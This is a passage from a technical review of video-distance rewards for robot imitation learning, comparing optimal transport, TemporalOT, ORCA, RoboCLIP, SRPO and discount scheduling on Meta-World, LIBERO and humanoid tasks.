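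The result depends on how distance grows with the difference between drawer openings. If any two different openings were exactly 1 apart, the two arms would tie at −3, which is an improvement but still gives no incentive to open the drawer. Zhu and colleagues describe variants that relax the fixed sums. Partial transport moves only a chosen fraction of the weight, and unbalanced transport allows a mismatch but penalizes it. Either could ignore a pause, but could also ignore a stage that matters.

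### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping is an older method for comparing sequences that run at different speeds, well known from speech recognition. It looks for the cheapest path through the table of distances, from the first frames of both videos to the last frames of both. Each move goes forward by one frame in one video or in both, and never back. The cost of the best path to entry $(t,j)$ is

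$$D_{t,j} = d_{t,j} + \min\big(D_{t-1,j},\; D_{t,j-1},\; D_{t-1,j-1}\big).$$

The column sums aren't fixed, so a single frame can match a whole pause. The arm that pulls at once matches its first frame to all four waiting frames and its last four frames to the fully open drawer, for a total of 0. The arm that never moves has to match its final frame to the openings 1, 2 and 3, for a total of −6. The path can't go back, so it also keeps the frames in order.

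The same freedom causes another failure when the demonstration moves faster than the agent can. Suppose the demonstration has only three frames, with openings 0, 1 and 5, and the arm can open the drawer by at most 1 per frame. An arm that opens the drawer fully passes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its frames at 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2 and 1 away from the nearest demonstration frame, so its total reward is −4. An arm that stops at 1 matches the second demonstration frame exactly until its last frame, which has to match the opening of 5 and is 4 away. Its total is also −4. If the demonstration jumps to 7 instead and the attempt lasts eight frames, the total is −9 for finishing and −6 for stalling.

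Huey and colleagues used a similar example to prove that dynamic time warping can fail to penalise an agent stuck at a middle stage, and they saw this happen when training an arm to pull up a lever. Even when the demonstration ran at the agent's own speed, agents trained with the dynamic time warping reward did less than half as well on average as those trained with plain optimal transport.

### TemporalOT

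Fu and colleagues kept the transport plan and its fixed sums, and added two sources of information about time. They call the result TemporalOT. The first change makes the costs less noisy by comparing short stretches of video instead of single frames:

$$\hat d_{t,j} = \frac{1}{k_c}\sum_{h=0}^{k_c-1} d_{t+h,\,j+h}.$$

With $k_c = 3$, the cost of pairing rollout frame 1 with demonstration frame 2 is the average distance over the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). Two frames that look alike by accident are less likely to be followed by similar frames.

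The second change is a mask that forbids pairings between distant times. Frame $t$ may match frame $j$ only if $|t-j|\le k_m$, with $k_m = 10$ in the main experiments. The Sinkhorn iterations enforce this by setting $K_{t,j}$ to zero outside a band around the diagonal. Setting $k_m = 0$ would return to comparing frame $t$ only with frame $t$, and a very large $k_m$ gives ordinary optimal transport. The mask does not enforce order inside the band. Even with $k_m = 1$, (A, B, A) can match (A, A, B) at zero cost, since this requires no pairing between frames more than one step apart.

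Fu and colleagues tested TemporalOT on nine Meta-World tasks with a frozen ResNet-50 and two demonstrations per task, moving the goal in every episode. An attempt counted as a success only if the task was solved at the last step. The average success rates after a million steps were:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| TemporalOT | 61.1% |
| Automatic discount scheduling | 35.9% |
| Plain optimal transport, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 35.5% |
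| Plain optimal transport, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 27.8% |
| Success signal only | 20.8% |

Automatic discount scheduling is an optimal transport method that changes the discount factor during training. The fairest comparison is with the 35.5% result, because TemporalOT also used $\gamma = 0.9$. The gain varied by task. Success rose from 48.8% to 97.6% on stick-push, but only from 7.0% to 8.4% on pushing a small cylinder across a table, where plain optimal transport with the higher discount factor reached 14.2%. In separate tests on individual tasks, removing either the context cost or the mask lowered performance, and which mattered more depended on the task.

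The band assumes that the agent and the expert move at about the same speed. Fu and colleagues tested this by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame of the demonstration. On a task where the arm puts a basketball through a hoop, success fell from 94.4% with every frame to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8%, respectively. They attribute the drop to the loss of important frames. The band may also contribute, since it points further from the right part of the video as more frames are skipped.

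When speeds do match, much simpler rules perform nearly as well as TemporalOT. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with simulator states, plain optimal transport averaged 43.5% over nine Meta-World tasks and TemporalOT 50.0%. Comparing frame $t$ of the attempt with frame $t$ of the demonstration gave 45.9%, and smoothing those rewards over time raised the average to 48.8%. The unsmoothed version beat plain optimal transport on all nine tasks, though often by less than a percentage point. Much of TemporalOT's benefit therefore seems to come from assuming that frame $t$ belongs near frame $t$, and less from solving the transport problem. TemporalOT's advantage over plain optimal transport was far smaller here than in Fu and colleagues' test, perhaps because distances between states are less noisy than distances between image features, so the context cost has less noise to reduce.

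### ORCA

ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), the method that Huey and colleagues propose, drops both the fixed sums and the band. It rewards the agent for having passed through all the stages of the demonstration in order, at whatever speed. It first turns each distance into a match score between 0 and 1,

$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda d_{t,j}},$$

and then computes the coverage $C_{t,j}$, which measures how well the first $t$ frames of the rollout have covered the first $j$ frames of the demonstration in the right order:

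$$C_{t,j} = \max\big(C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\big).$$

The first option keeps the coverage from the previous time step, so the agent doesn't lose credit for a stage by moving on. The second multiplies the coverage of the earlier stages by the current match with stage $j$, so a good match with a late stage gives a low value if the agent missed an early one. For the first stage, $C_{t,1}$ is the best match so far.

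If the reward were the coverage of the final stage, an agent could touch the goal once and leave. ORCA therefore uses

$$r_t = C_{t,J-1}\,P_{t,J},$$

the coverage of everything before the last frame times the current match with the last frame. An open drawer earns this reward only while it stays open.

Suppose a demonstration has three stages, A, B and C, and a match scores 1 and a mismatch 0.1. In a rollout that follows the correct order, the first frame matches only A, so $C_{1,2} = 1\times 0.1 = 0.1$ and the reward is $0.1\times 0.1 = 0.01$. The second frame matches B, which raises $C_{2,2}$ to 1 and the reward to $1\times 0.1 = 0.1$. The third frame matches C, which raises the reward to $1\times 1 = 1$.

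In the reversed order, the first frame matches C perfectly, but the coverage of A and B is only $0.1\times 0.1$, so the reward is again 0.01. The rollout reaches A only in its third frame, which leaves no time to visit B afterwards.

| Rollout | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| C, B, A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| A, B, B (stalls) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
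| A, C, C (skips B) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Unmasked optimal transport without the entropy term would give the first two rollouts the same perfect score. A pause in the demonstration does not lower a rollout's score under ORCA, because one rollout frame can cover several identical demonstration frames in a row.

Real features give a much weaker contrast than 1 against 0.1. Huey and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$. A cosine distance is at most 2, so $P$ can't fall below 0.14, and two similar-looking stages with a distance of 0.05 have a match score of 0.95. An agent that skipped one of them would lose only 5% of its reward. But small errors multiply. If every frame of a 125-frame demonstration scores 0.98 at best, the final coverage is $0.98^{125}$, or about 0.08.

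### Results on misaligned videos

Huey and colleagues made misaligned demonstrations for ten Meta-World tasks by leaving the first fifth of each video at its original speed and speeding up the rest by five to ten times. They also built four tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to move its arms into a given pose without falling over. Each humanoid demonstration has ten rendered frames between the starting and final poses, while the agent has 120 steps.

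The Meta-World columns below show the time the agent spent in a successful state divided by the expert's time, so an agent that finishes sooner than the expert can score above 1. The Humanoid column counts successful steps. "Threshold" is a hand-written rule that moves on to the next demonstration frame once the agent's observation is similar enough to the current one.

| Reward | Meta-World, aligned | Meta-World, misaligned | Humanoid |
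|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.26 | 0.16 | 10.4 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.21 | 0.01 | 5.1 |
| Plain optimal transport | 0.47 | 0.04 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 | 0.11 | 6.55 |
| ORCA from scratch | 0.33 | 0.49 | 62.7 |
| ORCA after TemporalOT | 0.57 | 0.50 | 43.3 |

Huey and colleagues report that ORCA improved on the best frame-matching method, from 0.11 to 0.50 on Meta-World and from 6.55 to 43.3 on Humanoid. Both comparisons somewhat overstate ORCA's advantage, because the simple threshold rule did better than TemporalOT on the misaligned Meta-World videos, and plain optimal transport did better than TemporalOT on Humanoid. ORCA still scored about three times as high as these stronger baselines. All methods did badly on pushing the small cylinder, which Huey and colleagues attribute to the visual distances.

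The Humanoid result is weak evidence about generic frozen features, because Huey and colleagues used a fine-tuned encoder. They found that off-the-shelf encoders gave rewards too noisy to train on, whatever the matching method, so better matching didn't remove the need for a distance suited to the task. They plot noisy curves for DINOv2 and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, but didn't run a full comparison of encoders under ORCA. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 9,038 labelled images to predict the positions of the humanoid's joints, and measured distances between the predictions. They also scaled down the reward when the predictions seemed uncertain and added a separate reward for standing upright.

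### Pretraining on an aligned reward

In the last row of the table, the agent trained on the TemporalOT reward for the first half of its steps and on ORCA for the second half. On aligned videos, this pretraining made a large difference, 0.57 against 0.33 without it. The stick-push task shows why. Without pretraining, the arm went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. It still got partial credit for the stages it skipped, because it was near the stick early in the attempt, and pushing the bottle gave it high credit for the later stages. Pretraining on TemporalOT taught the agent to spend time on every stage, and ORCA then taught it to move through them faster.

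Pretraining helps only if the agent learns something useful from the aligned reward. On Humanoid, where TemporalOT almost always failed, pretraining took up half the training time and lowered the average from 62.7 to 43.3. On the misaligned Meta-World videos, it made almost no difference. Somebody who has only one video and doesn't know how its timing compares with the robot's can't easily tell whether pretraining will help.

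ORCA from scratch also did worse on aligned videos than on misaligned ones, which is odd for a method that ignores speed. Video length may explain this. Speeding up four fifths of a video by five to ten times leaves only 28% to 36% of its frames, so the coverage is a product of far fewer factors. If length is the reason, dropping some frames from an ordinary demonstration might help ORCA, but Huey and colleagues did not test this directly. In a further test on three tasks, slowed-down demonstrations hurt ORCA more than sped-up ones. This also fits the length explanation, although Huey and colleagues point to poor pretraining as one cause.

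### When the starting positions differ

In the standard Meta-World setup, the agent and the expert start from nearly identical configurations. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) retested the matching rewards in *TimeRewarder* with more varied starting positions for the robot and the objects. They provided 100 demonstrations for each of ten tasks and scored each rollout against the demonstration that aligned best with it.

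TemporalOT did no better than plain optimal transport or automatic discount scheduling in this test, and its success rate was close to zero when the trajectories differed. Liu and colleagues argue that optimal transport could align the two videos by appearance because they started alike, and that the mask increases this dependence on similar starts. For example, if the arm starts further from the handle and reaches it 20 frames later than the expert, the correct match for each of its frames lies outside a ten-frame band.

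ORCA outperformed automatic discount scheduling on some tasks, but its results varied widely between tasks. Liu and colleagues blame the maximum in the recursion, which they say lets the agent skip frames without penalty, and the multiplication, which penalizes long demonstrations. The first criticism is slightly too strong, because skipping a frame still multiplies the coverage by that frame's best match score. But the penalty is close to zero when neighbouring stages look alike, as with the stick.

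The re-test also gave agents 200,000 interactions, instead of the million in earlier tests, and added a signal for completing the task to their reward. When Liu and colleagues removed that signal in a separate experiment, the agents never succeeded in the same training time. The researchers were also comparing the older methods with their own, a model trained on the demonstrations to predict how far apart in time two frames are. Still, a robot outside a simulator will rarely start exactly where the expert did, so their test is closer to practical use.

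### Matching short stretches instead of whole videos

If a frame's correct match may lie far from the diagonal, the band can move. Fu and colleagues tried centring it on the demonstration frame most similar to the current rollout frame, but required that frame to be no later in the demonstration than the current frame was in the rollout. The moving band did slightly better than the fixed one. This requirement assumes that the agent is never ahead of the expert.

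Two methods use local matches instead of aligning the whole attempt. *FOCUS* (2026) takes a short stretch of the agent's behaviour, samples several segments from the expert's trajectory, and uses transport costs to find which segments fit best. A badly timed segment then does less damage, because the agent can follow a better one. *ReGIL* (2026) also retrieves a local part of a single demonstration. It compares this approach with optimal transport and the masked version, and describes the choice as a trade-off rather than a strict improvement.

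Without the global plan, there are no column sums to force a rollout to account for the end of the demonstration. An arm that stays near the closed drawer can always be matched to a segment in which the expert is near it too, as with the nearest-frame reward. *FOCUS* acknowledges part of this limit, noting that its local weighting doesn't by itself pass credit beyond the short stretch or guarantee a good alignment of the whole attempt.

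## Comparing whole video clips by a single distance

The matching methods compare frames or short stretches and then combine the results. A video encoder $F$ can instead turn a whole rollout into one feature vector, $h = F(o_{1:T})$, and a video of a successful attempt into another, $\tilde h = F(\tilde o_{1:J})$. The reward is then a single number, such as $-\|h-\tilde h\|^2$ or the dot product $h\cdot\tilde h$.

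Comparing whole clips by a single distance can capture motion and order. Unlike plain optimal transport, an encoder that processes the frames together can distinguish a video of a drawer opening from the same video played backwards. This comparison also requires no alignment. Sampling the same number of frames from both videos corrects for a constant difference in speed, but not for a pause.

The drawback of using a single distance is that the whole attempt gets one score. Suppose the arm hooks the handle and then slips off at step 90 of 128. A frame-by-frame reward can drop at step 90, but a clip-level reward is only low overall, so the learning algorithm needs many more attempts to identify the first 89 steps as good.

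### RoboCLIP

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, built an early version of this reward. They used S3D, a video encoder trained on clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with descriptions. The method keeps 32 of the 128 frames in an attempt, encodes them, and compares the result with the vector of one demonstration:

$$r_t = 0 \;\text{ for } t<T, \qquad r_T = h\cdot\tilde h.$$

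S3D also encodes text, so a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer" can replace the video. The policy itself took the simulator's state as input, as in Huey and colleagues' experiments.

In a simulated kitchen, RoboCLIP's agent learned to move a kettle and open two kinds of cabinet from one video per task. Two adversarial imitation methods, which received the demonstration's simulator states, mostly failed to touch the objects. On three Meta-World tasks, the reference videos came from outside the simulator and showed animated hands pressing a button and opening a drawer, and a person opening a fridge. Before any training on the true reward, RoboCLIP's policies scored two to three times as high as the adversarial ones. However, the adversarial methods had only one demonstration each, and they usually need many.

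The learned movements show that the encoder responds to motion. In one kitchen video, the demonstrator twirled its wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The trained arm copied the twirl, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

Adding more demonstrations made the results worse. Averaging dot products with several demonstrations is the same as taking one dot product with their average vector, and the average of two good attempts may not resemble a good attempt.

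On harder tasks, such as turning on a tap, the arm sometimes approached the object but didn't finish. Sontakke and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each policy using the true reward, which nobody would have outside a simulator. Huey and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoint instead. They left RoboCLIP out of their results for misaligned videos because it failed on all ten Meta-World tasks, including pressing a button and opening a door, which it had earlier appeared to handle. The choice of checkpoint and the unevenly sped-up videos may explain part of the disagreement.

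### SRPO

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares failed attempts with the policy's own successes rather than with an expert video. The policy is a vision-language-action model that is first trained by behaviour cloning on one demonstration per task, then improved by reinforcement learning.

SRPO extends GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the policy attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure doesn't distinguish between failures. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a group in which every attempt fails therefore provides no learning signal, and that such groups are common when the starting policy is weak. SRPO grades the failures in six steps.

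1. Collect attempts, eight per group. The simulator reports which ones succeeded.

2. Encode each complete rollout $i$ with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, which gives one vector $h_i$.

3. Cluster the vectors of the batch's successes with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing to know how many there are. If some attempts place object A first and others object B, each strategy can have its own cluster centre $c_k$.

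4. Measure each failure's squared distance to the nearest centre:

$$d_i = \min_k \|h_i-c_k\|^2.$$

5. Turn the distances into rewards. With $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ as the mean and standard deviation over the failures, and $\phi(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$,

$$g_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the attempt succeeded,}\\[2pt] \alpha\,\phi\!\left(-\dfrac{d_i-\bar d}{\sigma_d}\right) & \text{if it failed.}\end{cases}$$

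The weight $\alpha$ is 0.8, so a failure always earns less than a success. (The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign, but its text says that smaller distances earn larger rewards.)

6. Update the policy. Each attempt's advantage is $A_i = (g_i-\mu_g)/\sigma_g$, where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new policy's probability of action $t$ divided by the old policy's, training maximises the average of

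$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. Actions in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the clipping limits how much one update can change them. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so SRPO still doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

Suppose one attempt succeeds and three fail, at squared distances of 2, 4 and 6:

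| Attempt | SRPO reward | SRPO advantage | Advantage with success/failure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.73 |
| Failure, distance 2 | 0.62 | 0.23 | −0.58 |
| Failure, distance 4 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Failure, distance 6 | 0.18 | −1.22 | −0.58 |

The closest failure has a positive advantage, so the update makes its actions more likely. This helps if the arm had nearly completed the task, but it also reinforces a failure that only looks like success. The normalisation would also give distances of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 exactly the same rewards as 2, 4 and 6, so when all failures are about equally bad, the ranking may be mostly noise.

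### Results on LIBERO

Fei and colleagues tested SRPO on four sets of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Average success rose from 48.9% after behaviour cloning to 99.2% after SRPO, which took 59 to 219 training steps per set. On the set with the longest tasks, success rose from 17.3% to 98.6%.

Most of this improvement probably doesn't depend on the distance. Three other systems trained with GRPO on success and failure alone reached 96.9%, 97.5% and 98.0%. SRPO's lead of one to two points is hard to interpret because the systems differ in other ways (two of the three also use a wrist camera and the robot's joint readings). Its lead is larger on the long tasks, where the others scored between 91.7% and 94.0%. In Fei and colleagues' own comparison, SRPO also learned faster than GRPO, especially on long tasks. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gave the worst result of the five weights they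 tried. The distance therefore seems to help mainly by speeding up learning on long tasks.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary imitation, they replaced the batch's successes with a fixed set of 50 expert trajectories per task. Training was slightly slower at first, then levelled off below full SRPO after nearly 1.4 times as many steps, and GRPO eventually caught up with the fixed-reference version. Fei and colleagues attribute this to fixed references becoming less useful as the policy finds its own ways to do the task. Comparing each failure with the single nearest success, without clustering, worked about as well early on but fell behind later, when there were more successes to summarise.

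### Pixels, ImageBind and V-JEPA 2

Fei and colleagues tested whether the choice of encoder matters by comparing V-JEPA 2 with raw pixels and with ImageBind, a general-purpose encoder, on 700 successful and 300 failed attempts from simulated and real robots. In the table below, monotonicity is the share of steps in a successful attempt at which estimated progress rises. Separation is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the final scores of successes and failures, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap.

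| Reward | Correlation with time | Monotonicity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.125 | 0.498 | 0.548 |
| ImageBind | 0.957 | 0.837 | 0.408 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.572 |

The two encoders' near-perfect monotonicity is less impressive than it looks, because the test measures the distance from longer and longer opening portions of a successful video to that same complete video. The portions share more and more frames with the whole, so the distance would tend to fall whatever the robot was doing. The pixel reward lacked this advantage because it compared single frames with the last frame. Fei and colleagues also selected successes that advanced steadily, without dropped objects or backtracking. Comparing ImageBind with V-JEPA 2 is fairer, since both went through the same procedure.

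The separation scores have a similar problem, because the test compares successes with their own videos but failures with cluster centres from other attempts, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Even so, pixels scored close to V-JEPA 2 and above ImageBind on this measure.

Training results give better evidence. The policy improved slowly with the pixel reward. With ImageBind, it improved faster at first but levelled off near 85%, while with V-JEPA 2 it kept improving. Other systems passed 96% on LIBERO without using a distance, so a poor distance may be worse than none, although differences between the systems make this uncertain.

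### The need for real successes

SRPO needs the simulator to identify which attempts succeeded, and it uses the distance only to rank the failed ones. Schaffer and colleagues cite this dependence on a success signal as a difference from their own proposal, which would determine success from the final frame.

The method also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 17.3%, about 22% of groups of eight independent attempts contain no success, though other attempts at the same task in the batch may still provide a reference. At 1%, about 92% of groups contain none. The drawer-opening arm starts from random movement, so it would have no successes to cluster. Expert videos could supply the missing successes, but the method would still need a way to decide which attempts earn the full reward.

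*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* offers a remedy that doesn't use distances. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, the method relabels the attempt as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". The policy can then learn from the attempt before it has completed the original task.

*DistAL* (2026) also combines a distance with a success signal, but rewards each step instead of the whole clip. It penalises the distance between the current frame's features and their nearest neighbours in the policy's training data. As with the nearest-frame reward, a policy can keep this distance small without finishing the task, so the method adds a large penalty for every failed attempt.

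In their real-robot experiments, Fei and colleagues did get a reward for each step, by scoring increasingly long portions of each recorded attempt and using the change in score from one step to the next. This is much like the difference reward for goal images. Across five tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard, they report average gains of 66.8% and 86.7% over supervised training for two vision-language-action models. The robots learned offline from demonstrations, so they couldn't search for ways to exploit the reward, as was also true in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

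### Generated videos as references

If no demonstration exists, a video generator may be able to make one. Fei and colleagues tried this on LIBERO with Cosmos-Predict2, without training it on the tasks, and judged the generated scenes too inconsistent to serve as references.

In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had more success with the video generator CogVideoX, which they usually fine-tuned on robot videos first. They sample 16 frames from the generated video and 16 from the agent's recent history, encode both sets with the generator's video encoder, and use the cosine similarity between the two encodings as a reward. They add this to the environment's reward and to a second reward based on a single generated frame, because they found clip-level goals alone "insufficient" for training a good policy. On a Meta-World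 bin-picking task, the combination raised the total reward from 398 to 822.

Removing the clip-level part lowered performance on a pick-and-place task, but it is less clear how much the video's content matters. On a simulated walking task, a real reference video gave a score of 784 and a generated one 782. On pick-and-place, generated videos with obvious errors, such as objects teleporting, still gave 574, compared with 796 for better videos and 454 for the environment's reward alone.

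*NIL* (Albaba, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses generated videos to teach simulated robots to walk. It compares eight-frame clips instead of whole videos. At each video frame, the reward includes the Euclidean distance between the vectors of the robot's last eight frames and the corresponding eight generated frames. This gives feedback during the attempt, but again assumes that the two videos run at the same speed. The reward also measures how well the robot's outline overlaps with the generated one, and penalises jerky or unstable movement.

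A humanoid robot trained this way scored 396.1, compared with 400 for the expert. With the clip distance alone, it scored 369.6, moved jerkily and stopped partway. With the movement penalties alone, it scored only slightly lower, at 363.6, but its motion was much less like recorded human walking. Removing the clip distance from the full reward lowered the score only to 387.3. The choice of generator made a larger difference, with scores ranging from 366.5 to 396.1 across five models.

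*Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing frames. The method fine-tunes a video generator on three to five expert clips, then generates a new reference video for each attempt from that attempt's first frame. Unlike a fixed demonstration, the reference therefore starts with the robot and objects in their actual positions. The agent earns reward for approaching the generated frames in order, with an extra reward for close matches. The method outperformed published RoboCLIP results on most of the Meta-World tasks where the two could be compared, but generating the videos is slow. Liu and colleagues also found that DINOv3 features changed greatly with blur and distortion in the generated frames but very little with small changes in the task, so they trained their own encoder on the expert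 clips.

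## Training a policy on the distance reward

A distance reward only scores an attempt, so a separate learning algorithm has to use the scores to improve the policy. Most image-based experiments with optimal transport use an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy $\pi$. The critic $Q(o,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ after observing $o$ and then follows the policy.

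### One pass through the training loop

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, use a typical version of the loop, which needs only the expert's images:

1. Collect a rollout. The arm follows its current policy with some random noise added, and records its images and its own actions. A single image doesn't show how fast things are moving, so each observation $o_t$ is a stack of three consecutive images.
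2. Encode the rollout with a frozen ResNet-50 and compute a transport reward for every step. The transport plan needs the complete rollout, so no step has a reward until the attempt is over. If there are several demonstrations, the method uses the one with the lowest transport cost.
3. Store the steps. Each observation, action and reward goes into a replay buffer with room for 150,000 steps. At 125 steps per attempt, that is 1,200 attempts.
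4. Update the critic. The learner draws 512 random steps from the buffer and moves $Q(o_t,a_t)$ towards the target
$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3\,\bar Q\big(o_{t+3},\pi(o_{t+3})\big),$$
where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The first three terms are stored rewards and the last is an estimate of everything after them.
5. Update the actor. The learner adjusts $\pi$ so that the critic gives its actions a higher value $Q(o,\pi(o))$.

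The actor never sees the distances themselves. It follows the critic's estimates, so any inconsistency in the rewards reaches the policy through the critic.

### Early rewards that depend on later frames

A transport plan matches the whole rollout at once, so a change near the end can change the reward for an early step. Suppose the demonstration shows a drawer at openings 0, 1 and 2, and the distance between two frames is the squared difference in opening. An arm that copies this exactly gets a reward of 0 for each frame. A second arm matches the first two frames but then lets the drawer slide shut, giving openings of 0, 1 and 0.

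The plan with the smallest total distance pairs the second arm's half-open frame with the demonstration's fully open one, because the arm's other two frames are farther from it. It splits the remaining two demonstration frames between the arm's two closed frames. The rewards are −0.17, −0.33 and −0.17. Both arms did the same thing in the first two frames, but the first arm earned 0 and 0 for them while the second earned −0.17 and −0.33. The second arm also receives its largest penalty for opening the drawer halfway, which was right, instead of for letting it close.

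Fu and colleagues illustrate this effect with two rollouts that share their first two actions. If the replay buffer holds both, the critic is trained on the same observation and action with different rewards and can only learn something like their average. That average shifts as the policy changes, even though the encoder and the demonstration stay fixed. They warn that this could make learning less stable, but they don't measure the effect.

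Other rewards avoid the problem. The distance to a goal image depends only on the current frame, or on two neighbouring frames in the difference version. ORCA's coverage depends only on the frames up to the present.

### Late rewards that hide a missed step

Liu and colleagues found a different problem in Meta-World's basketball task, where the arm has to grasp a ball and drop it through a hoop. When they rewarded the agent for imitating the whole demonstration, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the hoop. It quickly learned to grasp the ball when they rewarded it for imitating only the first part.

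The agent sometimes lifted the ball during training, but it usually then dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the hoop, so these attempts matched the later frames badly. When the empty gripper followed the expert's path, it matched those frames well.

Suppose that sweeping the ball away gives a reward of −0.3 per step for the first 20 steps and −0.1 per step for the next 80, while lifting and dropping it gives −0.1 and then −0.3 over the same steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are −10.0 for sweeping and −15.4 for lifting, so the actor learns from the critic to sweep the ball away instead of lifting it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are −2.8 and −1.2, so lifting has the higher return.

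Automatic discount scheduling, the method Liu and colleagues propose, therefore starts with a low discount factor and raises it as the agent masters more of the demonstration. If the agent can follow the first $k$ steps, the discount factor is

$$\gamma = \alpha^{1/k}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

This makes the reward at step $k+1$ count one fifth as much as the first reward, and later rewards count even less. The discount factor is 0.923 for $k=20$ and 0.984 for $k=100$.

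To estimate $k$, the method takes the first $k+1$ frames of the rollout and finds the most similar demonstration frame for each. If the agent is following the expert, the positions of these matches should mostly increase. The score is the length of their longest increasing subsequence. For matches at 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5 and 7, the score is 5, the length of 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. The method computes the same score between pairs of expert videos, and raises $k$ by one when the agent reaches at least 90% of the lowest expert score.

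This threshold requires at least two demonstrations, so it wouldn't work unchanged with a single video of a drawer. It also relies on the same feature distances as the reward, so if the encoder barely represents the ball, $k$ could rise before the agent has grasped it.

With ten demonstrations for each of nine Meta-World tasks, scheduling the discount factor gave the best final success rate on seven tasks and faster learning on eight. It beat four fixed discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99 and generally beat schedules that rose from 0.9 to 0.99 at a preset pace. As intended, the discount factor on basketball stopped rising for a while as the agent worked on grasping and lifting the ball.

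Fu and colleagues' later test, with two demonstrations instead of ten and a moving goal, is less favourable. On average, scheduling did no better than plain optimal transport with a fixed discount factor of 0.9, but the averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Fixed, $\gamma=0.99$ | Fixed, $\gamma=0.9$ | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.0% | 76.6% | 42.2% |
| Stick-push | 0.0% | 48.8% | 20.0% |
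| Lever-pull | 15.4% | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| Door-open | 46.2% | 30.2% | 52.0% |
| Window-open | 54.0% | 22.4% | 43.6% |

The low discount factor helped most on basketball and stick-push, where the arm has to pick something up before the rest of the motion is useful. It hurt performance on the door and window tasks. These results support Liu and colleagues' explanation of the problem more than they support their schedule. Two videos give the method very little data for setting its threshold, which may be why it did worse than the fixed value on the first three tasks. Results also varied a lot between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points for the scheduled agents on basketball.

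### ROT

*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) uses the transport reward to improve a policy already trained by behaviour cloning. The agent has less to discover because it can already roughly do the task. Hu and colleagues used this algorithm, ROT (regularised optimal transport), to compare encoders.

Simply continuing from the cloned policy doesn't work well. At the start of reinforcement learning the actor is decent but the critic is random, so the first updates push the actor in arbitrary directions and it forgets what it learned. ROT prevents this by keeping a cloning term in the objective. The actor maximises

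$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\big[Q(o,\pi(o))\big] \;-\; \beta\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\|a^e-\pi(o^e)\|^2\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed weight and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the critic's estimates and the expert's actions. ROT recomputes $\lambda$ during training. It takes a batch of observations from the replay buffer and asks the critic to compare the action of the original cloned policy with that of the current one. The share of cases in which the cloned action gets the higher value becomes $\lambda$. If that happens in 80% of the batch, $\lambda$ is 0.8 and cloning dominates. As the current policy overtakes the cloned one, the cloning term fades. This did as well as a carefully tuned schedule, and sometimes better.

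ROT trains its encoder by behaviour cloning on the task's own demonstrations instead of using an off-the-shelf one, and the encoder keeps changing during practice. To stop the reward from changing too abruptly as a result, ROT computes distances with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on 20 simulated tasks, with one to 50 demonstrations per task. It reached 90% of the expert's performance 7.8 times faster on average than the strongest earlier imitation methods. The speed-up was 8.7 times on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite and 8.9 times on seven from Meta-World, but only 2.1 times on three from OpenAI's robotics suite.

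They then trained a real arm on 14 tasks, with one joystick demonstration per task and an hour of practice, or about 6,000 steps. The arm's starting position varied, but the goals stayed fixed. ROT succeeded in 90.1% of trials, and the cloned policy alone in 36.1%. An adversarial method with the same pretraining and kind of cloning term succeeded in only 14.6%, so the choice of reward made a large difference within that hour.

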